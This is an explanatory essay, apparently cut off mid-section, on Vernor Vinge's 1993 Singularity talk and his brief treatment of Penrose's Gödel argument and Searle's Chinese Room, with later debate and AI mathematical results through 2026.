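# Vinge's 1993 reply to Penrose and Searle on whether a Singularity is possible

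## What did Vinge say about Penrose and Searle in 1993?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. He was the first to popularize the idea of a technological Singularity, meaning the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress would speed up beyond anything people could predict. His best-known statement of the idea is a talk he gave at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In it he named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as two people whose arguments might rule the Singularity out. He gave them one sentence and, later in the same paragraph, a parenthesis. He did not refute either of them there and, on a close reading, did not try to.

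### The talk and the forecast

The symposium, VISION-21, took place in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31. NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored it to encourage discussion of speculative, far-off technology. According to the foreword to NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers looked for keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields. Vinge was both a computer scientist and a novelist. His talk used an estimate of the brain's computing power by Hans Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon University roboticist who also spoke at the symposium. Vinge had written about the idea ten years earlier, in a 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine that he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

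In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defines the Singularity as the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence. He describes four ways this could happen: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks that "wake up" together with their users; links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman; and biological improvement of the human intellect. Any of these would be enough, because he expects greater intelligence to speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities in still less time.

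Vinge credits the core of this argument to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Vinge calls this intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thinks von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, however fast.

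The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge had just written "during the next thirty years", so he gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He bases the forecast largely on how steadily computer hardware had improved over the previous few decades. Penrose and Searle did not dispute that computers would get faster, but they doubted that a computer of any speed, given the right program, would amount to a mind, and a hardware trend cannot settle that. Vinge in effect sets the question aside near the start of the essay. He grants that most of the controversy in AI concerns whether people can create human equivalence in a machine, but *if* they can, he sees little doubt that they can build something more intelligent shortly afterwards.

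### The two critics

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), which Vinge cites, the Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human understanding, especially in mathematics, is non-computable, meaning that no program can reproduce it, however fast the machine. His main evidence is a theorem of Kurt Gödel's about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Penrose holds that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove.

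John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that running a program is never enough to understand what symbols stand for. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers may be as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them.

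### The passage

Vinge brings up Penrose and Searle at the start of a section headed "Can the Singularity be Avoided?". He opens with "Well, maybe it won't happen at all" and remarks that he sometimes tries to imagine the symptoms people should expect in that case. He is writing as a forecaster who wants to know how a world without a Singularity would look to the people living in it, so he discusses why a Singularity might not happen only as far as that requires.

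Vinge describes Penrose and Searle as making "widely respected" arguments "against the practicality of machine sapience". "Widely respected" describes the arguments' reputation without giving Vinge's own opinion of them. "Practicality" is a poor fit, since both men argued from principle and no amount of better engineering would have changed their minds. "Sapience" is loose enough to cover both intelligence and awareness, which causes trouble a few lines later.

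Vinge describes a workshop instead of replying to Penrose's and Searle's arguments. Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, held it in August 1992 on the question "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". Vinge reports that the participants "were not especially supportive of the arguments against machine intelligence". They generally agreed that a mind does not need a biological substrate and that algorithms are central to the existence of minds.

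The point about substrates does not answer either critic. Searle allowed in his 1980 paper that a man-made machine could think if it duplicated whatever in the brain causes thought, and that some other chemistry might do this. Penrose's objection is also to computation rather than silicon. Both men reject the central role of algorithms, and Vinge reports only that the workshop participants believed in it, without giving any of their arguments.

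The participants' belief is also weak evidence. The workshop's title was a question about how people will build such a machine, which assumes that they will. The host company had a stake in the answer too. Its co-founder, Danny Hillis, had opened his 1985 book *The Connection Machine* with the prediction that people would build, perhaps soon, a machine able to perform the functions of a human mind. Researchers who accept an invitation to a meeting like that have mostly made up their minds already, and they would have agreed with one another whether or not Penrose and Searle were right. Vinge nearly says this himself when he introduces the participants' opinion with "As you might guess from the workshop's title". He also gives little detail about the workshop. His bibliography lists it under Kurt Thearling's name as a "Personal Communication", and he doesn't list or count the participants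 or describe their discussion. Readers learn only that some AI researchers in 1992 were unimpressed by the two critics, which was already fairly clear.

Vinge then turns to something the participants did disagree about, the raw hardware power of the brain. He gives it five sentences, far more than he gives Penrose and Searle. Estimates differed enormously. A minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than most people believe, which would have left the machines of 1992 very far behind the brain. If this is true, Vinge writes, adding in parentheses "or for that matter, if the Penrose or Searle critique is valid", then "we might never see a Singularity". Instead, hardware would stop improving, and nothing would ever "wake up".

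Vinge's full reply in the 1993 text is a report of opinion followed by a weak conditional. He does not say whether the critiques are valid or put odds on them, and even if they hold, he says only that the Singularity *might* never come. This is still a real concession, because the rest of the essay depends on the Singularity being possible. Vinge begins the next paragraph with "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and argues that no government could stop it, since every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage that somebody will want. His claim of inevitability is therefore conditional on the point that Penrose and Searle dispute, which is whether the Singularity can happen at all.

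### What Vinge probably thought

Vinge presumably thinks it unlikely that a sound argument rules out a Singularity, since he would be surprised to reach 2030 without one. He also predicts that "the general critics of machine sapience" will have good press "for a while yet", because it is probably foolish to expect human-level machines until computers are as powerful as a brain. He seems to expect the critics to lose their audience as the hardware improves. That is a fair expectation for critics who point to what present machines fail to do, but less fair to Penrose and Searle, who made claims about computers of every size and speed.

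Vinge's only explicit judgment on Searle is in the bibliography. He notes that Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's 1980 paper in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), and adds, "This reprinting contains an excellent critique of the Searle essay." He does not summarise the critique or say which part of it persuaded him. He does not comment on Penrose's book in its bibliography entry.

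In the transcript of the symposium's panel discussion that NASA printed, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asks how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. Vinge answers that the word "design" may have to be weakened. He concedes that people cannot do it if designing a thing means understanding it as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But he says programmers were already using their tools to generate partial solutions, picking out what worked and doing more of it, and they need not understand the creature that results. He adds that parents are in the same position with their children. This answers one common reason for thinking superhuman machines impossible. It does not answer Penrose and Searle, because they were asking whether the machine would understand anything, and Vinge was talking about whether its makers would understand it.

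### Performance, understanding and hardware

Much of the difficulty in the 1993 paragraph comes from mixing three different denials. One sceptic may deny that machines will match human *performance*, meaning what a system can do, judged by its outputs regardless of what happens inside it. Another may grant the performance but deny that the machines would have any *understanding* or consciousness. A third may take no position on either question and deny that anyone will build enough *hardware*.

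Vinge's three doubters divide along these lines. The researchers who suspected that single neurons are powerful computers were worried about hardware. Searle denied that computers understand, but his thought experiment assumes excellent performance from the start, since otherwise the room would not be puzzling. Penrose also denied that computers can understand, but he held that understanding affects what people can do, so a machine without it would eventually fail at mathematics that people can manage. His argument, if it works, therefore limits performance as well as understanding. Vinge draws the same consequence from all three views in a single sentence.

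The Singularity, as Vinge defines it, depends on performance and hardware but not on understanding. Good's ultraintelligent machine is one that surpasses people in intellectual activities, and the runaway begins when it designs a better machine than they can. Vinge allows for the "far-fetched possibility" of a human-equivalent mind that runs on weaker hardware and thinks slowly, but such a mind would do little to speed up progress. If a machine out-designed every engineer without understanding what it was doing, the next machine would still be better, and so would the one after that. Understanding would matter to the Singularity only if performance required it, which Penrose asserted and Searle did not.

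Vinge's choice of words obscures this. He writes of machines that are "awake", of networks that "wake up", and of "self-aware machines", as though awareness and superhuman ability would arrive together, and he may well have believed they would. Moravec wrote that way too. In his paper for the same symposium, he credits an ordinary chess program with thoughts, sensations and a consciousness of "pure chess". Yet when an audience member at the panel complained that the speakers kept talking about speed and had no means of recognising a higher intelligence, Moravec proposed a test of performance. Vinge's runaway requires only a machine that passes this test, which could be beating people at business or any similar practical criterion.

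Vinge's concession has another gap, because Penrose and Searle were writing about what a program can do on its own. Two of the essay's four routes, close links between people and computers and the biological improvement of the brain, build on human beings, and nobody doubts that human beings understand things. Vinge calls such routes Intelligence Amplification, and later in the essay he says this is very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. He never points out that, if he is right, both critics could be correct and a Singularity could still arrive through Intelligence Amplification.

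### Later versions

Vinge (1993) kept the passage almost word for word in *Technological Singularity*, a revision for the winter issue of *Whole Earth Review*. He later returned to the subject at least twice. In 2003 he annotated the essay and named two trends to watch, and in 2007 he gave a talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking.

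Vinge comes closest to ranking the objections in notes he added in 2003, which are printed between the paragraphs of the original essay in Vinge (2013), the reprint of *Technological Singularity* in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*. He still finds the range from 2005 to 2030 "reasonable" and leaves the sentence on Penrose and Searle unchanged. But he writes that the paragraph "misses what I think is the strongest argument" against a Singularity. This argument is that people might have all the raw hardware power they need and never manage to organise the software. It is an engineer's doubt about performance, and it doesn't depend on whether minds are computable or whether the person in Searle's room understands Chinese.

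## Does Penrose's argument limit what machines can do?

Penrose's objection threatens Vinge's position more than Searle's does, because it implies limits on what machines can do as well as on what they can understand. Penrose supported it with a logical argument that mathematicians can do something no program can, and with a physical proposal about how their brains do it. Most logicians who have written about the logical argument reject it, and most scientists doubt the physical proposal. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems also proved theorems that Penrose's view gave little reason to expect from them.

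### The Gödel argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows people to be more than machines, and Penrose adapted the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* covers both men's versions. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The argument then goes:

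1. Take any consistent formal system F that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.
2. Gödel's method produces a sentence, G(F), which amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". F cannot prove it.
3. A human mathematician can nevertheless see that G(F) is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that F cannot, so the mathematician's mind is not F.
5. A program that produces proofs amounts to a formal system, and F could be any of them. So no program matches the mathematician's mind.

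Steps 1 and 2 are Gödel's theorem, which nobody disputes. In *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the usual reason for step 3: if G(F) were false, F could prove it, "which is absurd". But this is absurd only if F never proves anything false, so the mathematician has to know that already to take step 3.

Suppose F is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A mathematician can use Gödel's reasoning to prove that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional too, because Gödel found a way to translate statements about proofs into statements about numbers, and his reasoning still works after the translation. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If it could, it could also prove its Gödel sentence, and Gödel had shown that it cannot.

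A mathematician who wants to drop the "if" must therefore know from somewhere else that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The mathematician can, for example, use set theory, a stronger system in which people can construct the whole numbers and check that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of them. But a program that derives theorems from the axioms of set theory can find the same construction and so prove the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic too. Set theory has its own Gödel sentence, which the mathematician can assert only by assuming that set theory is consistent. A programmer can add that assumption to the program, and at every stage a program with one more axiom can do what the mathematician does.

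People also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on logical axioms that he took to be true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so anyone who had "seen" the truth of the Gödel sentence for Frege's system would have been wrong. Wrigley, a logician at the London School of Economics, therefore thinks it is a mistake to conclude from Gödel's theorems that no computer could implement a mind (*Gödel and the nature of the mind*).

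Penrose tried to repair the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He imagines a mathematician who supposes "I am F", meaning that F captures everything she can establish with certainty. She is sure that her own methods lead only to truths. On this supposition, F proves only truths, and so does F′, the larger system formed by adding the statement "I am F" to F. The Gödel sentence of F′ must then be true. She worked this out from the supposition that she is F, so F′ ought to be able to prove the sentence, but by Gödel's theorem F′ cannot. Penrose concludes that she is not F.

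The philosopher David Chalmers replied in a 1995 review that her certainty about her own methods leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a computer. Suppose she considers the sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence." If she became certain of it, it would be false, and she is sure that she is never certain of a falsehood. So she concludes that she will never be certain of it. But that is what the sentence states, so she is now certain of it. This reasoning does not involve F or programs. Penrose therefore cannot attribute his own contradiction to the assumption that she is a program, since her belief that she is infallible is enough to produce a contradiction.

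### The quantum proposal

In the abstract of his 2019 talk *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, Penrose maintains that a conscious brain is a product of physical laws. He accepts that computers can simulate physical processes very precisely over a huge range, and cites the close match between calculations from Einstein's theory and the signals of merging black holes. If the brain is physical and does something non-computable, some physical process must be non-computable, and Penrose needs to find one.

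Penrose looks for a process that no computation can reproduce in the collapse of quantum states. A quantum object can be in a combination of several states at once, called a superposition, but only one state remains when somebody measures it. Standard quantum mechanics treats the outcome as random, which would not help Penrose's argument, because a computer with a source of random numbers can imitate randomness. He proposes that collapse is a real event connected with gravity, that it happens in a non-computable way, and that each collapse brings a moment of "proto-consciousness". The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. On their joint theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch-OR), the microtubules coordinate vast numbers of collapses into conscious experience.

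Most scientists think the brain is too warm and wet for this, according to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017), a profile based on an interview. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum effects in microtubules would break down within 100 quadrillionths of a second, far too soon to influence a thought. Hameroff and colleagues replied that Tegmark had modelled a different arrangement from theirs. They calculated a much longer time, but still far below the 25 milliseconds the theory requires. In 2013 a Japanese team reported vibrations in microtubules, which Penrose and Hameroff took as support. The theory has gained a little respectability since. The interviewer for Closer To Truth, a series on science and philosophy, spoke to both men in 2025 and said he was still sceptical but no longer "extremely" so.

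Better evidence for quantum effects in neurons would not by itself add much support to Penrose's case, though. A classical computer can eventually calculate anything that an ordinary quantum computer can. Penrose needs quantum collapse to be non-computable, and for that he relies on a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has yet written. When Nautilus asked whether he was calling for a science that does not yet exist, he said, "That's right. Exactly." He expects such a science to be non-computable mainly because of the Gödel argument, so if that argument fails, the physical proposal loses most of its motivation.

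### Vinge's answer in 1995

Vinge replied to Penrose in a February 1995 talk to the San Diego chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery, which the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick (2001) reports in *Excerpts from The Spike*. Vinge started from Penrose's own assertion that there is nothing mystical about the process, and did not contest the Gödel argument or the claim about neurons. He argued that if the process is physical, engineers can learn to use it. The research might take extra decades, but the result would be a machine with whatever the brain has. He then asked, "What do you build five months after that!" and what the machine itself would build five months later.

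This answer is much better than the one in Vinge's 1993 essay, where he conceded that there might never be a Singularity if Penrose was right. By 1995 he was treating the objection as a reason for delay.

Chalmers (2010) makes the same point more carefully in *The Singularity*. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. Penrose would object that no computer can emulate a brain. Chalmers replies that a singularity does not require the AI to be a classical computer, or even a computer at all. If brains use non-algorithmic quantum processes, Penrose has given no reason why artificial systems could not use them too.

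The answer depends on people being able to engineer the process, and they may be unable to do so even if it is physical. There is some reason for optimism, because every human embryo grows the necessary equipment from ordinary materials at body temperature. If nobody could manufacture a substitute, engineers might still use living neurons, or improve human brains by the biological route Vinge had already described. It is hard to see how Penrose could rule all of this out while insisting that the brain is physical.

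Vinge's "five months" is harder to defend. He expected rapid improvement because computer chips had been improving rapidly, but a device that ran on gravitational collapse would not be a chip. Engineers might be able to build one as good as a brain but no better, or each improvement might take another few decades. In that case machines would match people without a runaway increase in intelligence.

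Vinge's answer also gives no date. This is not a problem for Chalmers, who is content with human-level AI "within centuries", but Vinge had said that he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030. If it has to wait for a theory of quantum gravity, and then for engineering based on that theory, nobody can predict its date from the trend in computer hardware. So even if Vinge's answer works and Penrose is wrong about whether a Singularity is possible, Penrose's argument could still undermine Vinge's forecast.

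This matters only if machines need the special physics, and by the end of 2026 there was a good deal of evidence that they do not need it for mathematics.

### What AI has proved

Gödel's theorem does not rule out a machine that finds proofs people have missed. A program can write out every string of symbols in order of length and check whether each one is a valid proof. Given enough time, it will find a proof of every theorem in the system. The search would be extremely slow, because with an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of strings 1,000 characters long has 1,699 digits, and many proofs are far longer. Mathematicians find deep proofs without trying all the strings, and someone who agrees with Penrose may think they use a non-computable insight that programs lack. This claim goes beyond the Gödel argument, and unlike that argument, evidence can count for or against it.

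The evidence from 2025 was suggestive. In July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. But these problems were written for school pupils, and the people who set them knew the answers. The gains were smaller on open research problems. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have got any one of these results with a few months' work.

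Later results were far more significant. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The blogger ejhong noted in *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"* that OpenAI had announced that a model disproved a conjecture about this problem in a single attempt. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Only one had been solved before. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also reports rumours among mathematicians about the origins of the proof, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations.

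The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, dates from 1859 and concerns how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. It states that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. In August an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude tried to prove it and failed, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

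If Alpöge supplied all the ideas, the proof is no evidence against Penrose. By his own account he supplied some of them, but Claude seems to have done more than calculate. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and that he found the right setting in which to look for something similar. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says one of Claude's suggestions, about how many times to repeat a central construction, was enough to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He also admits to having little mastery of one branch of mathematics that the proof relies on.

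Other results involved much less human guidance. In October OpenAI released 377 of them, most produced from a single prompt, according to the newsletter writer Leo Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The new proofs were not in the models' training data. The models did learn from proofs that people wrote, and a defender of Penrose can rightly say that human insight reached them that way. But if a program can get from old proofs to new ones of this depth by computation alone, it is not clear why non-computable insight would be needed.

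The Riemann proof also does not test the Gödel argument, because the whole proof belongs to one fixed formal system. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, checked which assumptions it uses and found only Lean's three standard axioms. A mechanical search of that system would therefore have reached the proof eventually. The proof counts against the idea that nobody could find it in a reasonable time without powers that computers lack, but it does not show that a program can do all the mathematics that people can.

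In November 2026, a Yam News report on the seven prize problems listed P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem as still open. The Riemann proof did not yet have a complete explanation that people could read. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein posted a 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written with the help of three AI systems, but it still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses.

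### Penrose's recent views

Penrose has kept to his position. In December 2020 he told an interviewer that he doubted the technological singularity would ever happen, and joked that the dates most experts had predicted for it were already past, though Vinge's range still had ten years left. His main worry about AI, quoted in Fink's *Roger Penrose's singular mind* (2020), was "that people will believe machines actually understand things". He was still arguing from Gödel in February 2025, in the interview *Gödel's theorem debunks the most important AI myth* (This Is World, 2025).

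In the 2020 interview, Penrose gave examples of symmetrical chess positions in which a person sees that the game must be a draw, while a computer keeps calculating moves and misses it. Fink took this inability to abstract as a sign that machines were unlikely ever to surprise people with original insights, which looks like a poor prediction six years later. Chess was also an odd choice for an argument about computability. It is a finite game, so a computer with enough time could settle any position, and Penrose's examples show at most a weakness in the chess programs of the day.

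The way mathematicians checked the Riemann proof gives Penrose a better case. A computer can confirm that the Lean code proves a certain formal statement, but it cannot prove, in the same sense, that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. For that, the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on experts who had examined the wording. People also chose Lean's axioms, and they believe those axioms because they think they understand what the axioms are about. Penrose can argue that these steps require understanding, and that Claude has only shown how far a machine can go once people have done them.

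The same episode suggests that people do this part less mysteriously than Penrose supposes. Some of them worried that Lean's own logic might contain a flaw. They used two checking programs that come with a formal proof that neither can accept a false proof, rather than relying on seeing that the logic was consistent. That formal proof assumes set theory, so the human experts relied on a stronger system just as a program would, which is the regress from the Gödel argument. To check what the statement means, Rubinstein used Claude to run a check that includes an explanation of why the formal theorems express what they should. Penrose could reply that Claude did not understand the explanation, but he would then no longer be pointing to anything the machine fails to do.

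## Does the Chinese Room count against a Singularity?

Vinge could have accepted Searle's whole argument in 1993 and kept his forecast, because Searle never claimed that a computer would fail at any task. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about whether Searle was right, and both sides have drawn new arguments from language models.

### The argument

In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one example, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although this is not stated in the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had no objection to "weak AI", the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind. He distinguished it from "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right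 program literally understands the story.

To test strong AI, Searle imagines himself in the Chinese Room, doing the computer's job. He follows an English rulebook that matches Chinese symbols to one another by shape alone, and he does not know that the people outside call the symbols questions and answers. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. The people outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he knows that the English ones are about hamburgers and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about. He reasons that running the program gives the computer no understanding of Chinese, because he has everything the computer has and running it gives him none.

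Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, set the argument out in steps:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for having a mind.

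Most of the dispute is about step 3, which the room is supposed to establish. Searle had a second argument for it. The man in the room might get bored and decide that the symbols stand for chess moves, and somebody at the window might read them as stock market predictions. Searle concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own. This argument is less convincing for a long conversation than for a few symbols. Someone who read an hour of Chinese as a chess game would soon find illegal moves, and would have to keep changing the code to remove them.

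### The man and the system

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man does only the work of a computer's processor, while the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, but still would not understand Chinese.

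This answer assumes that no part of a person can do something the person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland disagrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He points out that parts of the brain solve tensor equations when people catch cricket balls, though most of those people could not solve the equations themselves. The philosopher David Cole points out that if somebody asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands these questions, it is somebody other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is poor evidence that nobody does.

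These replies expose a gap in Searle's reasoning, but they do not show that the system understands anything. Searle complained that his opponents simply insisted that it must understand, which was true of some of them.

The critique that Vinge called "excellent" in his bibliography is a version of the systems reply. Hofstadter and Dennett printed it after Searle's paper in *The Mind's I*. They accuse Searle of hiding the scale of the task. He starts with a program like Schank's, which a person could work through by hand in days or months of tedious work. Then he switches, without comment, to a program that could pass for a native speaker, whose rules might fill billions of pages. Hofstadter and Dennett think readers who keep those pages in mind will see that nearly all the understanding must be in the pages rather than the man. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a person and some "bits of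 paper" could jointly understand Chinese. The two sides later quarrelled over this phrase in The New York Review of Books because *The Mind's I* had misquoted it as "a few slips of paper".

The point about scale gives readers much more reason to distrust their intuitions about the room than to think that billions of pages understand Chinese. Hofstadter and Dennett's second point is better. They treat the room as one setting of a machine for producing thought experiments, with five "knobs": the material of the simulation, how finely it copies the brain, its size, the size of the "demon" who operates it, and the demon's speed. The philosopher John Haugeland had chosen different settings, imagining a woman whose neurons can no longer pass signals to one another and a tiny, extremely fast demon who does it for them by tickling each neuron at the right moment. Searle agreed that this woman would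 still understand things, because her neurons "still have the right causal powers".

Searle judges whether there is understanding in Haugeland's case by looking at the woman and ignoring the demon. In the Chinese Room, he looks at the man, who plays the demon's role, and ignores the Chinese speaker. His reason is consistent, since the woman has real neurons and the room has only paper. But his argument then depends on a belief that neurons have special powers, and the man's ignorance of Chinese gives that belief very little support.

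### Robots, simulated brains and neural networks

Other critics accept that the room understands nothing and propose to improve it, for example by putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs so that its symbols have some connection with hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera would only send the man more symbols, and that the man would move the robot's arms without knowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that a man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of link between symbols and the world, but saw no reason to conclude that every link would be wrong.

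A different proposal is to simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man doing this with water pipes, opening and closing valves to match the firing of the neurons. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn mocked this view by imagining surgeons gradually replacing a person's neurons with chips that do the same job. If Searle is right, the person will keep talking exactly as before but will at some point stop meaning anything by it.

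Searle thought people confuse simulation with the real thing. He remarked that nobody expects to get milk from a computer simulation of lactation. This is true, but a simulated adding machine gives real sums. The two sides disagree, roughly, about whether understanding is more like milk or more like addition.

In 1990 Searle extended the argument to neural networks, which the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had suggested might escape it. He replaced the room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of part of a network. None of them understands Chinese. He added that one man could compute in sequence anything a network computes in parallel. The Churchlands answered that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, just as a brain has features that its neurons lack. Searle accepted that this was possible but said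 such features would have "nothing to do with computation".

Searle's point about sequence applies to today's language models, since a person with enough paper and time could do all their arithmetic by hand. In his reply to the Churchlands, Searle argued only that running a program is not enough to make a machine understand. He did not claim to have proved that no computer has a mind. He wrote that there was no compelling logical reason why his own computers could not give off consciousness along with their heat, although he considered the idea scientifically out of the question.

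### A room that designs computers

Searle assumes that the Chinese answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. Some native speakers of Chinese design computer chips. Suppose the rules are good enough to pass for one of them, and someone outside asks the room for a better chip. The man follows the rules and passes out a design he cannot read. A factory builds the chip, which then runs the same rules faster than any man could, and its owners ask it for the next design. The owners can also ask for better rules, if the rules they have are good enough. No step requires understanding in Searle's sense, and the result is Vinge's runaway.

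Searle would have had little reason to object. He wrote that a system could have human capacities in some area without any "intentionality", the philosophers' term for being about something, and gave his desk adding machine as an example. Likewise, a chip design works equally well whether or not its designer knew what it was for.

The Chinese Room is no evidence *for* a Singularity, because Searle assumed good performance only for the sake of argument and did not show that anybody could write rules that achieve it. He also assumed only that the machine is as good as a person, and Vinge's Singularity requires a better one. But the argument sets no upper limit on performance, and Vinge needed a limit to justify his concession. Searle gave no reason to expect "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work", which Vinge blames for the levelling off of computer hardware in a world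 without a Singularity.

Chalmers made the point explicitly in 2010. For his argument about a singularity, he defines intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. The argument can then hold even if Searle is right about what is missing inside the machine. Chalmers argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would still transform the world, whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

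In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers claimed that the argument works even if intelligence *is* understanding. One of his reasons is his earlier argument from brain emulation, since he expects an emulated brain to understand as much as a person. This will not persuade a follower of Searle, who thinks an emulated brain understands no more than the water pipes do. Chalmers argues separately that a copy of the brain's computational structure would have a mind, but he would have to win that dispute first, and his stipulation about behaviour lets him avoid it.

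In 1993 Vinge wrote as though machines would "wake up" and become superhuman at the same time. Five years later he was less sure. The economist Robin Hanson had collected comments on the Singularity from several writers, and had argued that people could understand superhuman minds at least in general terms. In his reply, Vinge conceded that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. Such a creature would be much like a person with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". It would correlate vast amounts of information unconsciously, and its decision-making part might not be especially deep. He noted that people already depend on unconscious processes for many things, including creativity.

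Vinge was discussing whether people could understand superhuman minds, and he did not connect the remark with Searle. He also kept a self-aware part at the top and did not ask whether it was necessary at all. Still, if most of the superhuman ability can come from processes that are not conscious, the machine's "waking up" contributes much less to the Singularity than the 1993 essay implies.

### What language models change

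When Searle wrote his paper, no one had a program that could do what he imagined, but by 2025 several companies had something close. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported two preregistered experiments. Each judge spent five minutes texting with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it over the person 73% of the time. Without the persona, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

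Five minutes of chat is a much easier test than the one in Searle's room, but a harder test would not have troubled Searle, because he assumed that the machine would pass. Evidence about what happens inside the models is more relevant.

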